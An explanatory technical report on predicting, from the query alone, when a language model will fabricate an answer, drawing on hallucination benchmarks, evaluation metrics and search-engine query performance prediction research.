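# Predicting from the query alone when a language model will fabricate

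## What is predicted and how a prediction is scored

Language models answer factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is true. Researchers commonly call the false answers hallucinations. Fabrication is a narrower term for a false answer that the model states as fact, which excludes refusals and "I don't know". Most methods for catching fabrications are post-generation detectors, which check the finished answer or ask the same question several times and compare the results. A query-only predictor works before the model produces the first word of an answer. It uses the text of the question, outside statistics about the question's subject, and the numbers that the model computes while it processes the question. Search-engine researchers have long studied the related problem of predicting which queries will return poor results, which they call query performance prediction.

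Suppose a model that cannot search the web is asked for the birthdays of Albert Einstein and Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Many documents give Einstein's, which is 14 March, but few give Kalai's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to give a date only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

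Three different dates reveal the fabrication, but only after the model has answered three times. The wording doesn't help to predict it, since the two questions differ only in the name. A count of how often each name occurs in the training text would separate them, and so might the model's internal state after it has processed the name. There is also a statistical reason to expect some success, because part of the risk depends on the subject of the question and exists before the model answers. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from patterns in the data. After the first stage of training, the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of these facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a model that has completed only that stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays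 wrong.

### Fabrication, error and abstention

OpenAI's summary of the same research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), sorts responses to questions with one right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. Nearly every error is a fabrication. The exception is a hedged guess such as "possibly 15 June, but I'm not sure", which gives a wrong date without stating it as fact. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts such a reply as an error and reserves "hallucination" for wrong answers given with confidence. Many other grading schemes have no separate category for hedged guesses.

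A model can only fabricate if it attempts an answer, so for a question q the probability splits into two factors:

P(fabricate | q) = P(attempt | q) × P(wrong | q, attempt)

A model "attempts" a question when it commits to an answer. OpenAI reports results for two of its older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. The earlier o4-mini abstained on 1% and answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, so a ranking by accuracy alone would put it slightly ahead. Multiplying the share of questions attempted by the share of attempts that were wrong gives 0.48 × 0.54 = 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.99 × 0.76 = 0.75 for o4-mini. o4-mini attempted about twice as many questions, and its share of wrong answers among attempts was about 40% higher.

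Error risk is the probability that a given model, with given settings, answers a given query wrongly. If the model can abstain, error risk is the probability that it attempts an answer, P(attempt | q), multiplied by the probability that an attempt is wrong. Many experiments force an answer, which sets P(attempt | q) to 1, so error risk equals the second probability. Most people mean this second probability when they ask whether a question is "hard" for a model, but it predicts fabrication poorly in models that can decline to answer.

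### How often models guess

The best current evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model, which has no access to tools, gets a difficult factual question with a short, exact answer. It is instructed to answer only if confident and told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions, each asked once (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

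Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that are incorrect, partially correct, or not attempted. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

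A predictor that estimates only the probability that an attempted answer would be wrong gives GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon the same score, close to 1, on a question that neither model can answer correctly. Yet Astra will produce a false answer to such a question more than half the time, and Argon about one time in 25.

The rate differs from P(attempt) because it leaves out every question the model got right, including lucky guesses, and counts a partially correct answer among the failures but not among the guesses. By itself, the rate is also a poor guide to how many falsehoods a user will see, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. The share of all questions that a model answers falsely is the rate multiplied by the share it doesn't answer correctly. The accuracy and net scores on the benchmark's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, together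 with the October figures, are enough to calculate this share for four models.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Fully correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2 |

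Values marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, and the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark but gives roughly six times as many wrong answers as Argon, which gets fewer than half the questions right. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Fable in accuracy, so at least 21% of its responses are not fully correct. Of those, 59% are wrong answers, which is at least 12 per 100 questions.

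The rate also depends on the model's settings and the choice of questions. Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning effort, but Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% at medium effort. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Argon's rate as 15% in September. A month later, on a revised question set, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. The revision dropped saturated and public questions, added new ones and repaired ambiguous or erroneous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A faulty answer key makes a right answer look like a fabrication, which would distort the rate most for a model that seldom guesses. This may be why Argon's rate fell so far, though the new questions could also have caused the drop.

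Figures called hallucination rates can measure different things. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis, which measured something different, reports a rate of about 50% for the same model.

### Turning a query into a risk score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, a list of often several thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in one vector by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. To train it, researchers have the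 model answer a set of questions, grade the answers, and adjust the weights until high values correspond to wrong answers. Some train on the error rate over many sampled answers instead of a single grade. An assessor also predicts wrong answers, but it uses the question text or a numerical summary of it, so it works on models whose activations are unavailable.

Probes, assessors and plain popularity counts each produce one number per question, so the same metrics can score all of them. The six questions below and their scores are invented.

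| Whose birthday? | Risk score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A computer scientist | 0.9 | wrong date |
| A city councillor | 0.8 | "I don't know" |
| A second-division footballer | 0.6 | wrong date |
| A national poet | 0.3 | right date |
| Marie Curie | 0.2 | right date |
| Albert Einstein | 0.2 | right date |

Two of the six responses are fabrications, so the base rate is 33%. Base rates vary widely between question sets. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), people graded answers from three small open models. They found a false claim in 72% of answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and in 30% on the trivia set TriviaQA.

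AUROC, the main metric in most studies, measures how well the scores rank bad cases above good ones. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, defines it as the area under a curve that plots, for every possible threshold, the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged. Equivalently, it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as half. The table has two bad cases and four good ones, which make 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The computer scientist outranks all four good cases, and the footballer outranks the poet, Curie and Einstein but not the councillor. The AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

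With so few cases, a single pair moves the result by 0.125, so a careful study reports an interval. *PARALLAX* (2026), a re-examination of published detectors, counts an AUROC as reliably high only if the lower end of its 95% interval is at least 0.80. It also compares each method with a baseline that uses only the surface text, and treats a difference under 0.05 as a warning that the method has added nothing. This comparison is very important for query-only probes, because a probe that has only learned which topics are hard can appear to have found something inside the model. The study also shuffles the test labels and checks for an AUROC near 0.50, but this catches very little, because fixed scores average an AUROC of 0.5 against shuffled labels whatever the probe has learned.

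Halving every score in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.875 but lowers the computer scientist's risk from 90% to 45%. Such a change can damage calibration, which means that about 30% of the questions given a risk of 0.3 should turn out wrong. To compute the usual summary, expected calibration error, one sorts the questions into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of bad cases, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. With two bins of three questions each, the upper bin has an average score of 0.77 and an observed share of 0.67, and the lower bin has 0.23 and 0. The gaps of 0.10 and 0.23 give a calibration error of 0.17. Halving the scores raises it to 0.20.

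Coverage and selective risk measure what happens when a system uses the score to decide which questions to answer. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With no screening, the model answers five of the six questions and gets two wrong, so coverage is 83% and selective risk is 40%. If the system blocks every question with a score of 0.7 or more, four answers remain and one is wrong, so coverage is 67% and selective risk is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces coverage to 50% and leaves no errors. Some papers report rejection accuracy, which is one minus selective risk. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) does this and also averages rejection accuracy over all thresholds. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

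### What the labels do to the results

The table counts the "I don't know" in the councillor row as harmless. Many studies would count it as a hallucination, because they use only two labels and an abstention does not match the answer key. Relabeling that row gives three bad cases and three good ones. The risk score then ranks the bad case above the good one in all nine pairs, so the AUROC rises from 0.875 to 1.00, and the base rate rises to 50%. The AUROC rises even though the predictor is no better, because the predictor now gets credit for flagging a question on which the model did what it should.

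The difference between "not correct" and "wrong" matters more for some models than for others. On SimpleQA, 76% of o4-mini's responses were not correct and 75% were wrong answers, so the two labels nearly coincide. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the figures are 78% and 26%. A perfect predictor of "not correct" for Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience would flag 52 of every 100 questions, but the model would fabricate answers to only about two of them. Results with two-way labels therefore largely reflect fabrication in models that nearly always answer, but mainly missing knowledge in models that often decline.

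The rules used to label answers as correct can also disagree with human graders. Valjakka and colleagues list the rules used in several well-known papers. Many of these rules accept an answer if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1, passes a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5. They compared such rules with human grades on 900 answers. The cut-offs that agreed best with the human grader were between 0.03 and 0.07, about a tenth of the usual values, because a correct full sentence shares few words with a one-word reference. Even at those cut-offs, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.81 between two human graders. The problem is probably smaller in studies that ask for one-phrase answers.

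Using a strong model as the grader does not by itself make the labels reliable. When GPT-5.4 was told to mark any claim the reference did not support, it labelled 144 of 147 acceptable answers from the small model Mistral-7B as hallucinations. When told to mark only contradictions and false details, it labelled 40 of them as hallucinations. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of detection from internal representations, has GPT-4o compare each answer with the question and the true answer and label it correct or incorrect. This avoids the trouble with word overlap but leaves no third label for an abstention. Exact matching is the crudest rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a failed match may only mean that the list of accepted answers was too short.

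### The ceiling when answers are sampled

Even with perfect labels, the best possible query-only predictor can score well below an AUROC of 1.0, because chat systems usually choose each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. The same question can therefore get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next, and a predictor that has only the query cannot tell which will occur.

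Suppose a model answers 100 questions once each. For 50 of them the error risk is 0.2, for the other 50 it is 0.8, and the predictor gives each question its exact risk. On average the high-risk half yields 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, and the low-risk half yields 10 wrong and 40 right. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one wrong and one right case:

- In 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs the wrong case comes from the high-risk half and the right case from the low-risk half, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
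- In 40 × 10 + 10 × 40 = 800 pairs both cases come from the same half and have the same score. Ties count half, which is worth 400.
- In 10 × 10 = 100 pairs the wrong case has the lower score.

The AUROC is (1,600 + 400) / 2,500 = 0.80. No other query-only predictor can beat this on average, because ranking questions by their true risk is the best available order, and within each half, neither the query nor anything the model has computed from it indicates which sampled answers will be wrong. A post-generation detector doesn't have this limit because it also uses the sampled answer.

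More generally, if half the questions have risk r and half have risk 1 − r, where r is below one half, the ceiling on AUROC is 1 − r. It is 0.95 for risks of 0.05 and 0.95, but only 0.60 for risks of 0.4 and 0.6. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ceiling is 5/6, or about 0.83. When the software always takes the most likely token and the computation is exactly repeatable, each question is either always right or always wrong, and the ceiling is 1.0. An AUROC of 0.78 on sampled answers could therefore be close to the best possible or far from it. Finding out which requires sampling each question many times and estimating how the risks are distributed. A predictor can also score better on one model than on another merely because the first model's risks are closer to 0 or 1.

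### Kinds of distribution shift

All these metrics describe one set of questions, one model and one group of settings. A distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which someone uses the predictor. The topic can change, as when a probe trained on questions about film stars is used on questions about case law. The task can change from recalling a name to counting the letters in a word, where errors have other causes. The wording can change if the training questions came from a tidy exam-like collection and real users type fragments with spelling mistakes. The right answer to a question about an office-holder can change after the model's training ends. The developer can also replace the model. When OpenAI's top Astra model changed from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 between late October and mid-November 2026, its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose from 50% to 59%,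 so a predictor fitted to the old version would start from an outdated estimate of how readily the model guesses.

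## Query difficulty prediction in search engines, and its transfer to language models

A search engine that works well on average can still fail badly on particular queries. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002), in *Predicting Query Performance*, give the example of a user who wants to know who competed in the 1988–1989 soccer World Cup and types "World Cup" into a collection of news articles. Most of the articles that mention those words many times are about World Cup chess tournaments, so the results are mostly about chess, with only occasional articles on soccer. The query looks reasonable but fails because of what the collection contains, which the user has no way of knowing.

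An engine that could detect a difficult query might ask the user to clarify it or switch to another ranking method. *Query Performance Prediction for Neural IR* (Faggioli, Formal and colleagues, 2023) adds that administrators could use the predictions to find queries that need manual attention. In The Noisy Channel's *not all queries are created equal* (2010), a search specialist formerly at the software company Endeca suggested adapting what users see to the engine's confidence in its results.

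To judge a predictor, researchers need to know how good the search results were. They measure this with test collections, in which people have marked the documents relevant to each query. Many of these collections come from the evaluation series TREC. To compute average precision, a common quality score, researchers go down the ranked list, note at each relevant document what share of the documents so far are relevant, and average those shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the engine ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. Another score, nDCG@10, covers only the top ten results and gives more weight to relevant documents near the top.

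Retrieval quality is a matter of degree, so search researchers usually report the correlation between predicted and measured quality instead of an AUROC. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rank orders. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A Pearson correlation of 0.3 means that the predictions account for only 9% of the variation in measured quality between queries.

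### Predictors that need no search

A pre-retrieval predictor uses only the query and statistics about the collection. The simplest is average inverse document frequency, or average IDF. In a collection of N documents, of which df(t) contain the term t:

IDF(t) = log10(N / df(t))

The prediction is the average IDF of the query's terms. Suppose a collection has one million documents, of which 50,000 contain "birthday" and 10 contain "Kalai". The IDF is log10(20) = 1.3 for "birthday" and log10(100,000) = 5 for "Kalai", so the query "Kalai birthday" scores 3.15. A rare term like "Kalai" narrows the search to a handful of documents, which are likely to be the ones the user wants, while "birthday" still leaves 50,000.

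Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, describe two other predictors of this kind. Both use tf-idf weights, which multiply a term's number of occurrences by its IDF. SCQ measures the similarity of the query to the collection as a whole:

SCQ(q) = sum over the terms t of tf(t, C) × IDF(t)

Here tf(t, C) is the number of times the term t occurs in the collection C, usually on a logarithmic scale. A term that occurs 5,000 times in 500 documents gets a higher weight than one that occurs 5,000 times in 5,000 documents, because the collection has more concentrated material about it.

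VAR asks whether a term can separate one document from another:

VAR(q) = average over the terms t of the variance of tf(t, d) × IDF(t) across the documents d that contain t

If every document that mentions "birthday" does so once, the variance is zero and the term doesn't help the engine rank those documents. A term that occurs once in some documents and 40 times in others has a high variance and is more useful for ranking.

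### Predictors that use the results

Post-retrieval predictors also use the documents that the engine returns. The clarity score, which Cronen-Townsend and his co-authors introduced, measures whether those documents share a topic. It starts from the documents that contain at least one query term and gives each a weight according to how likely its word frequencies would be to generate the query. The weighted average of their word frequencies is P(w|Q), the probability of the word w in text associated with the query Q. The score compares these probabilities with the word frequencies of the whole collection, Pcoll(w):

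Clarity(Q) = sum over all words w of P(w|Q) × log2(P(w|Q) / Pcoll(w))

A request for predictions of changes in the prime lending rate scored 2.85 bits. The largest contribution came from "bank", which isn't in the query but is common in the matching documents. The query "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" scored only 0.37 bits, because the matching documents had little in common and their vocabulary resembled that of the whole collection.

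Two other predictors use only the retrieval scores, the numbers by which the engine ranks documents. Let s(d) be the score of a document and s(C) the score of the entire collection treated as one huge document. Weighted information gain (WIG) compares the average score of the top k results with that baseline, and normalized query commitment (NQC) measures how widely the top scores spread:

WIG(q) = average of s(d) over the top k results − s(C)

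NQC(q) = standard deviation of s(d) over the top k results / s(C)

The collection as a whole stands in for an irrelevant document, so a large WIG suggests that the top results match the query unusually well. The argument for NQC is that a wide spread of scores indicates less drift from the query's topic.

Two queries can have the same WIG but different NQC. Suppose the top five results score 14, 12, 9, 8 and 7 for one query and 10.2, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9 and 9.8 for another, and the collection scores 5 for both. The top results average 10 in each case, so WIG is 5 for both queries. NQC is 0.52 for the first query and 0.03 for the second, whose top results have nearly equal scores.

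### How well the classic predictors work

In the original experiments, the Spearman correlation between clarity and average precision ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 across the TREC test sets. Average IDF needs only a table of word counts, yet its correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.47 and was higher than clarity's on one set.

IDF did worse in a larger test of 1,804 queries, which covered 50 topics with many wordings of each. Clarity reached 0.39 over the whole set, while average IDF was close to random. IDF did much better when Cronen-Townsend and colleagues compared different wordings on the same topic, and they concluded that it was particularly poor at comparing queries across topics. That weakness would also matter for a language model, since its users ask about many different topics.

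Clarity can be high even when a query retrieves documents on the wrong subject. One topic in the test was the financial health of the telecommunications company MCI, and one query for it was "Multiport Communications Interface", apparently because software had expanded the acronym incorrectly. The query had high clarity but zero average precision, because the matching documents were coherent but had nothing to do with the company. Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft later moved closer to question answering by applying clarity to passages, counting a passage as relevant if it contained the correct answer text.

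A predictor's apparent accuracy also depends on how retrieval quality is measured. Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models*, tested WIG on the results of BM25, a standard keyword ranking formula, for TREC's 2019 deep learning queries. WIG had a correlation of 0.52 with nDCG@10, but 0.11 with a measure that depends only on the position of the first relevant result.

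### When neural retrievers replaced keyword matching

BM25 can find only documents that share words with the query. Neural retrievers use a language model to represent the meaning of queries and documents as numbers, so they can match "car" with "automobile". This weakens the case for predicting query difficulty with IDF, SCQ and VAR, which are based on word counts.

Faggioli and colleagues tested 19 predictors on seven keyword systems and seven neural ones based on BERT, an early language model. On Robust '04, a collection with 249 queries, pre-retrieval predictors had an average correlation with nDCG@10 of 0.26 for keyword systems but only 0.06 for neural ones. Post-retrieval predictors averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 for both.

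On Deep Learning '19, which has 43 queries, the average correlation over all predictors was 0.38 for keyword systems but only 0.13 for neural ones. The neural systems had learned from training data for the same passage collection and ranked its passages much better than the keyword systems did. BERT-QPP, a neural predictor that Faggioli and colleagues trained separately for each retrieval system, also did poorly on neural systems, averaging 0.05 compared with 0.42 on keyword systems.

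A side experiment points to the cause. It compared three versions of the same neural retriever that differed in how far they could expand a query or document with related words. Most predictors did best on the version with the least expansion, which is the closest to keyword matching. The predictors also did worse on neural systems for the queries where the two types of system differed most in quality, which are the queries where predictions would be most useful for choosing between them.

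Score-based predictors such as NQC also have trouble with neural rankers. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *RAQG-QPP*, attribute this to the distribution of the rankers' scores, which often have fixed upper and lower limits. They run similar queries from a search log, or variants that a language model writes, and combine the predictions for all of them. On neural rankers, this beat the best earlier method based on query variants by up to 30%.

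Meng and colleagues had a fine-tuned language model judge the relevance of up to 200 results per query, then calculated retrieval quality from its judgments. On the 2019 queries, these estimates had a correlation with nDCG@10 of 0.72 for BM25 and 0.71 for a neural retriever, compared with 0.53 and 0.57 for the best earlier predictors. Showing the same base model a few examples and asking it to rate the whole list with a single number gave a correlation of −0.02 for BM25. The method works well because it grades the results one by one, but this takes a lot of computation and can only happen after the search.

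Query difficulty predictors are still not robust, even for systems that match keywords. Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction*, compared predictors on four collections and found that accuracy depended most on the collection, followed by the ranker. Some predictors that worked moderately well on two collections failed on the other two. Using the predictions to choose a processing method for each query produced marginal gains.

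### What corresponds to what

A neural retriever's success depends on both its training and the collection it searches. Faggioli, Formal and colleagues (2023) therefore built a predictor that compares a new query with the retriever's training queries to estimate how much the retriever can rely on memorization. When a language model answers without searching, its training text fully replaces the collection as the source of answers.

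| Role | Keyword search engine | Language model answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | document collection | training text, as far as the model has retained it |
| Cheap statistic | number of documents containing a term | number of times the training text mentions the subject |
| Output | ranked list with retrieval scores | possible answers with their probabilities |
| Standard of correctness | relevance judgments | reference answer and grading rule |
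| Measured quality | average precision or nDCG | error rate |
| Prediction before the output | pre-retrieval predictor | query-only predictor |
| Prediction after the output | post-retrieval predictor | post-generation detector |

The analogy between search engines and language models is imperfect in several ways. A search engine has exact counts for its collection, whereas the developers of most leading language models don't publish their training text, and a model may have retained little of a document it saw in training. A language model's counterpart to the ranked list is its set of possible answers and their probabilities, but the user normally sees only one answer. The alternatives and the probabilities stay hidden unless someone samples the model repeatedly or records its token probabilities.

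Failures are also easier to recognize in search than in a language model's output. A bad search returns real documents, and the soccer fan can see at once that they are about chess, whereas a fabricated birthday looks just like a correct one. The closest case in search is the "Multiport Communications Interface" query, for which every sign of coherence was present even though the answer was missing.

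A keyword search engine barely processes a query before it looks up the matching documents, so it produces nothing comparable to a language model's activations. A probe on those activations can therefore use information that was unavailable to pre-retrieval predictors, though it still works without any output.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* that repeated sampling carries over to language models that rank search results. They had each model produce 20 sampled rankings and measured how well these agreed with its main ranking. For four models, agreement had a Spearman correlation of 0.34 to 0.39 with a version of nDCG@10. When they asked models directly for their confidence, most of the answers were above 0.8, far higher than the quality of the rankings justified. High agreement doesn't guarantee a good ranking either, because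 a model can make the same relevance mistake every time.

### The reversal of sign

Word rarity is the predictor that most obviously fails when transferred directly from search to language models. Suppose 10,000 of the million documents in the earlier example contain "Einstein", which gives the name an IDF of 2. "Einstein birthday" then has an average IDF of 1.65, compared with 3.15 for "Kalai birthday". The Kalai query is easier for a keyword engine, as its higher score predicts. The engine has only ten documents to sort through, and if one of them gives the date, that document will probably rank near the top.

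The Kalai question is harder for a model answering from memory, because so few documents give his birthday. Rare terms make a query easier for keyword search, but a model without search does worse on questions about rare entities. Using average IDF unchanged to predict a model's accuracy would therefore rank these two questions in the wrong order.

Reversing the sign fixes this pair, but IDF still measures the rarity of individual words rather than of the subject. An obscure person can have a name made of common words, such as John Baker, and a question about a famous person can contain an unusual verb. Averaging over all the words mixes the rarity of the subject with the rarity of everything else in the question. A count of how often the training data mention the subject better reflects what the model had a chance to learn.

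In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which puts retrieved passages in the model's prompt, a rare name makes the right passage easier for a keyword engine to find but the answer harder for the model to recall. The first effect raises the accuracy of the final answer and the second lowers it, but both increase the benefit from retrieval, which should be large when the model can't recall a fact that the engine can easily find. Average IDF should therefore be most likely to succeed at predicting this benefit.

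### Predicting when retrieval helps

Dado and colleagues tested this target. One of them, David Carmel, had co-written a book on estimating query difficulty with Elad Yom-Tov in 2010. They define the gain from retrieval for each question as a logarithm:

Gain = log((quality with retrieval + ε) / (quality without retrieval + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The gain is positive when the retrieved passages improved the answer and negative when they made it worse. Retrieval helped on average in every dataset, but on HotpotQA more than 30% of questions had a negative gain.

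The experiments used two models, Falcon-3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two retrievers, BM25 and the neural retriever E5. For each question, the retriever searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model answered once from the question alone and once with the top five 100-word passages in its prompt. The questions came from NQ-Open (a set of real search queries), HotpotQA and TriviaQA, with 3,600 test questions from each. Three automatic measures compared every answer with the reference answer: the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text), a similarity score from a model that processes both answers together, and the probability that the reference answer implies the model's answer.

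The table gives the range of Pearson correlations between predicted and actual gain across all 36 combinations of two models, two retrievers, three datasets and three measures.

| Predictor | Information it uses | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|
| IDF, SCQ and VAR | question and collection statistics | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| WIG, NQC and similar | retrieval scores | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| Bert-Ret | text of the question and passages | 0.12 to 0.50 |
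| Internal Prober | activations, with and without passages | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Uncertainty | token probabilities in both answers | −0.04 to 0.56 |
| Bert-Gen-2A | text of the question, passages and both answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

Dado and colleagues call the pre-retrieval predictors entirely ineffective here, which seems right. Rare words had only a faint trace of their expected effect. On NQ-Open, average IDF correlated at 0.08 to 0.14 with the gain from BM25, which benefits from rare words, but only at −0.05 to 0.05 with the gain from E5. Word counts may be too crude a measure of what a model has learned.

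For each dataset, Dado and colleagues trained Bert-Ret, Internal Prober and Bert-Gen-2A on 24,000 questions with known gains. Bert-Ret is a text classifier adapted to output a predicted gain. Bert-Gen-2A has the same design but also receives both answers, which gives it a large advantage. For instance, when the two answers are identical, the gain must be zero.

Internal Prober predicts the gain from adding passages before the model generates either answer. The model processes the question alone in one pass and with its passages in another. In each pass, a small trained layer converts the final activations into an estimate of answer quality, and the predicted gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the two estimates. Training also adds small adjustable components to the model, called LoRA adapters, that reshape the activations for this task, so the method is more than a simple probe. Internal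 Prober requires the model to generate 82% to 95% fewer tokens than Bert-Gen-2A does.

The adapted activations contain much more useful information than word counts or retrieval scores. In Dado and colleagues' results table, the version of Bert-Gen that sees only the answer written without retrieval has a higher correlation than Internal Prober in 29 of the 36 combinations, often by a small margin. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that Internal Prober beats a version of Bert-Gen that sees only one answer. When they let Falcon generate the beginning of both answers before applying the prober, accuracy on TriviaQA rose most with the first tokens and levelled off at about eight.

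These correlations are for gain, not error risk. The gain is zero if a model answers perfectly both with and without retrieval, and it is zero too if the model fabricates equally bad answers both times. The logarithm also distorts the gain, because an improvement in quality from 0.001 to 0.01, both useless, counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1. Half of Internal Prober estimates the quality of an answer from the question alone, as a query-only predictor of error would, but the published correlations are only for the ratio.

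### Choosing whether to use the passages

Dado and colleagues then had the model answer with the passages if the predicted gain was positive, and without them otherwise. They compared this policy with always using the passages and with an oracle that always picks the better answer. The useful measure of a predictor is the share of the gap between those two that it closes.

With BM25, Internal Prober closed between 4% and 60% of the gap, and Bert-Gen-2A closed between 22% and 84%. With E5, which retrieves better passages, Internal Prober ranged from −4% to 33%, so in a few cases it did slightly worse than always using the passages. Bert-Gen-2A ranged from −6% to 82%.

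Each predictor in that comparison had been trained on the same quality measure later used to evaluate it. Dado and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o grade Falcon's answers with BM25, which mostly reversed the predictors' order. For predictors trained on embedding similarity, average quality on NQ-Open was 0.477 when Falcon always used the passages, 0.492 with Bert-Gen-2A, 0.501 with Internal Prober and 0.558 with the oracle. On HotpotQA, Internal Prober improved quality much less, from 0.525 to 0.530.

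The policy improves answers but doesn't save any searches, because the predictors need the retrieved passages as input. Skipping the search would require a prediction from the question alone, and of the predictors in this study only IDF, SCQ and VAR could make one. The training and test questions came from the same datasets, so the results don't show how well the trained predictors would work on unfamiliar kinds of question. Both models are also tiny by late-2026 standards.

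### Predicting answer quality directly

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, distinguish answer quality from retrieval utility. Answer quality is how good the model's answer is when it has the retrieved passages, and retrieval utility is the difference in quality between answering with and without them. They measured quality by word overlap between the answer and the reference. Llama-3-8B answered 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ-Open, using the top two documents from BM25, from E5, or from BM25 with the neural reranker MonoT5.

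Answer quality was easier to predict than utility. The best single search-engine predictor had a Spearman correlation of 0.22 to 0.30 with answer quality and 0.19 to 0.20 with utility, depending on the retriever. No predictor was best for all three retrievers. NQC's correlation with answer quality was 0.12 for E5 but −0.13 for MonoT5, so anyone who used it the same way for both would have trusted the wrong questions with one of them.

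Tian and colleagues also gave their predictor the model's perplexity on the retrieved documents, given the question, calculated before the model wrote its answer. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. Even a relevant document can make the model's answer worse. For a question about who won the most MVP awards in the NBA, one relevant document mentioned a player with a record six awards but left out his name. The model gave the right answer, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, without the document but failed with it.

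Before any answer was generated, combining the search-engine predictors with perplexity and measures of document quality raised the best correlation with answer quality to between 0.29 and 0.33. The perplexity of the finished answer alone reached 0.26 to 0.30, so on this dataset, measuring the model's confidence in its answer was no better overall than combining the signals available beforehand. Using the early signals and answer perplexity together gave 0.37 to 0.40. As the number of retrieved documents rose from two to ten, the early signals became less accurate and answer perplexity became more accurate.

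The pre-generation result for utility was at most 0.24, well below Internal Prober's 0.35 to 0.61 for gain. Training may explain part of the difference, since Tian and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula to a few ready-made scores while Dado and colleagues adapted the model itself. But the studies also define the benefit of retrieval and measure answer quality differently, and they report different types of correlation coefficient, so the size of the gap means little. The near-zero correlations for IDF, SCQ and VAR show that these predictors can't forecast the benefit of retrieval. Neither study tested them against the accuracy of a model's answers, so it is unknown whether they can forecast error.

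### Models that write their own searches

In agentic RAG, the model decides as it reasons when to search and what to search for, and it may search several times. A predictor can score the model's own queries. Tian, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Am I on the Right Track?* for Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two systems built on a seven-billion-parameter model, using the same 3,610 questions and post-retrieval predictors such as NQC.

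The predicted quality of the first search correlated positively but weakly with the quality of the final answer, between 0.01 and 0.25. For conventional search, the same kind of predictor can reach correlations above 0.5. Predicted quality also tended to fall from one search to the next, likely because easy questions need only one or two searches, so the later searches are for hard questions.

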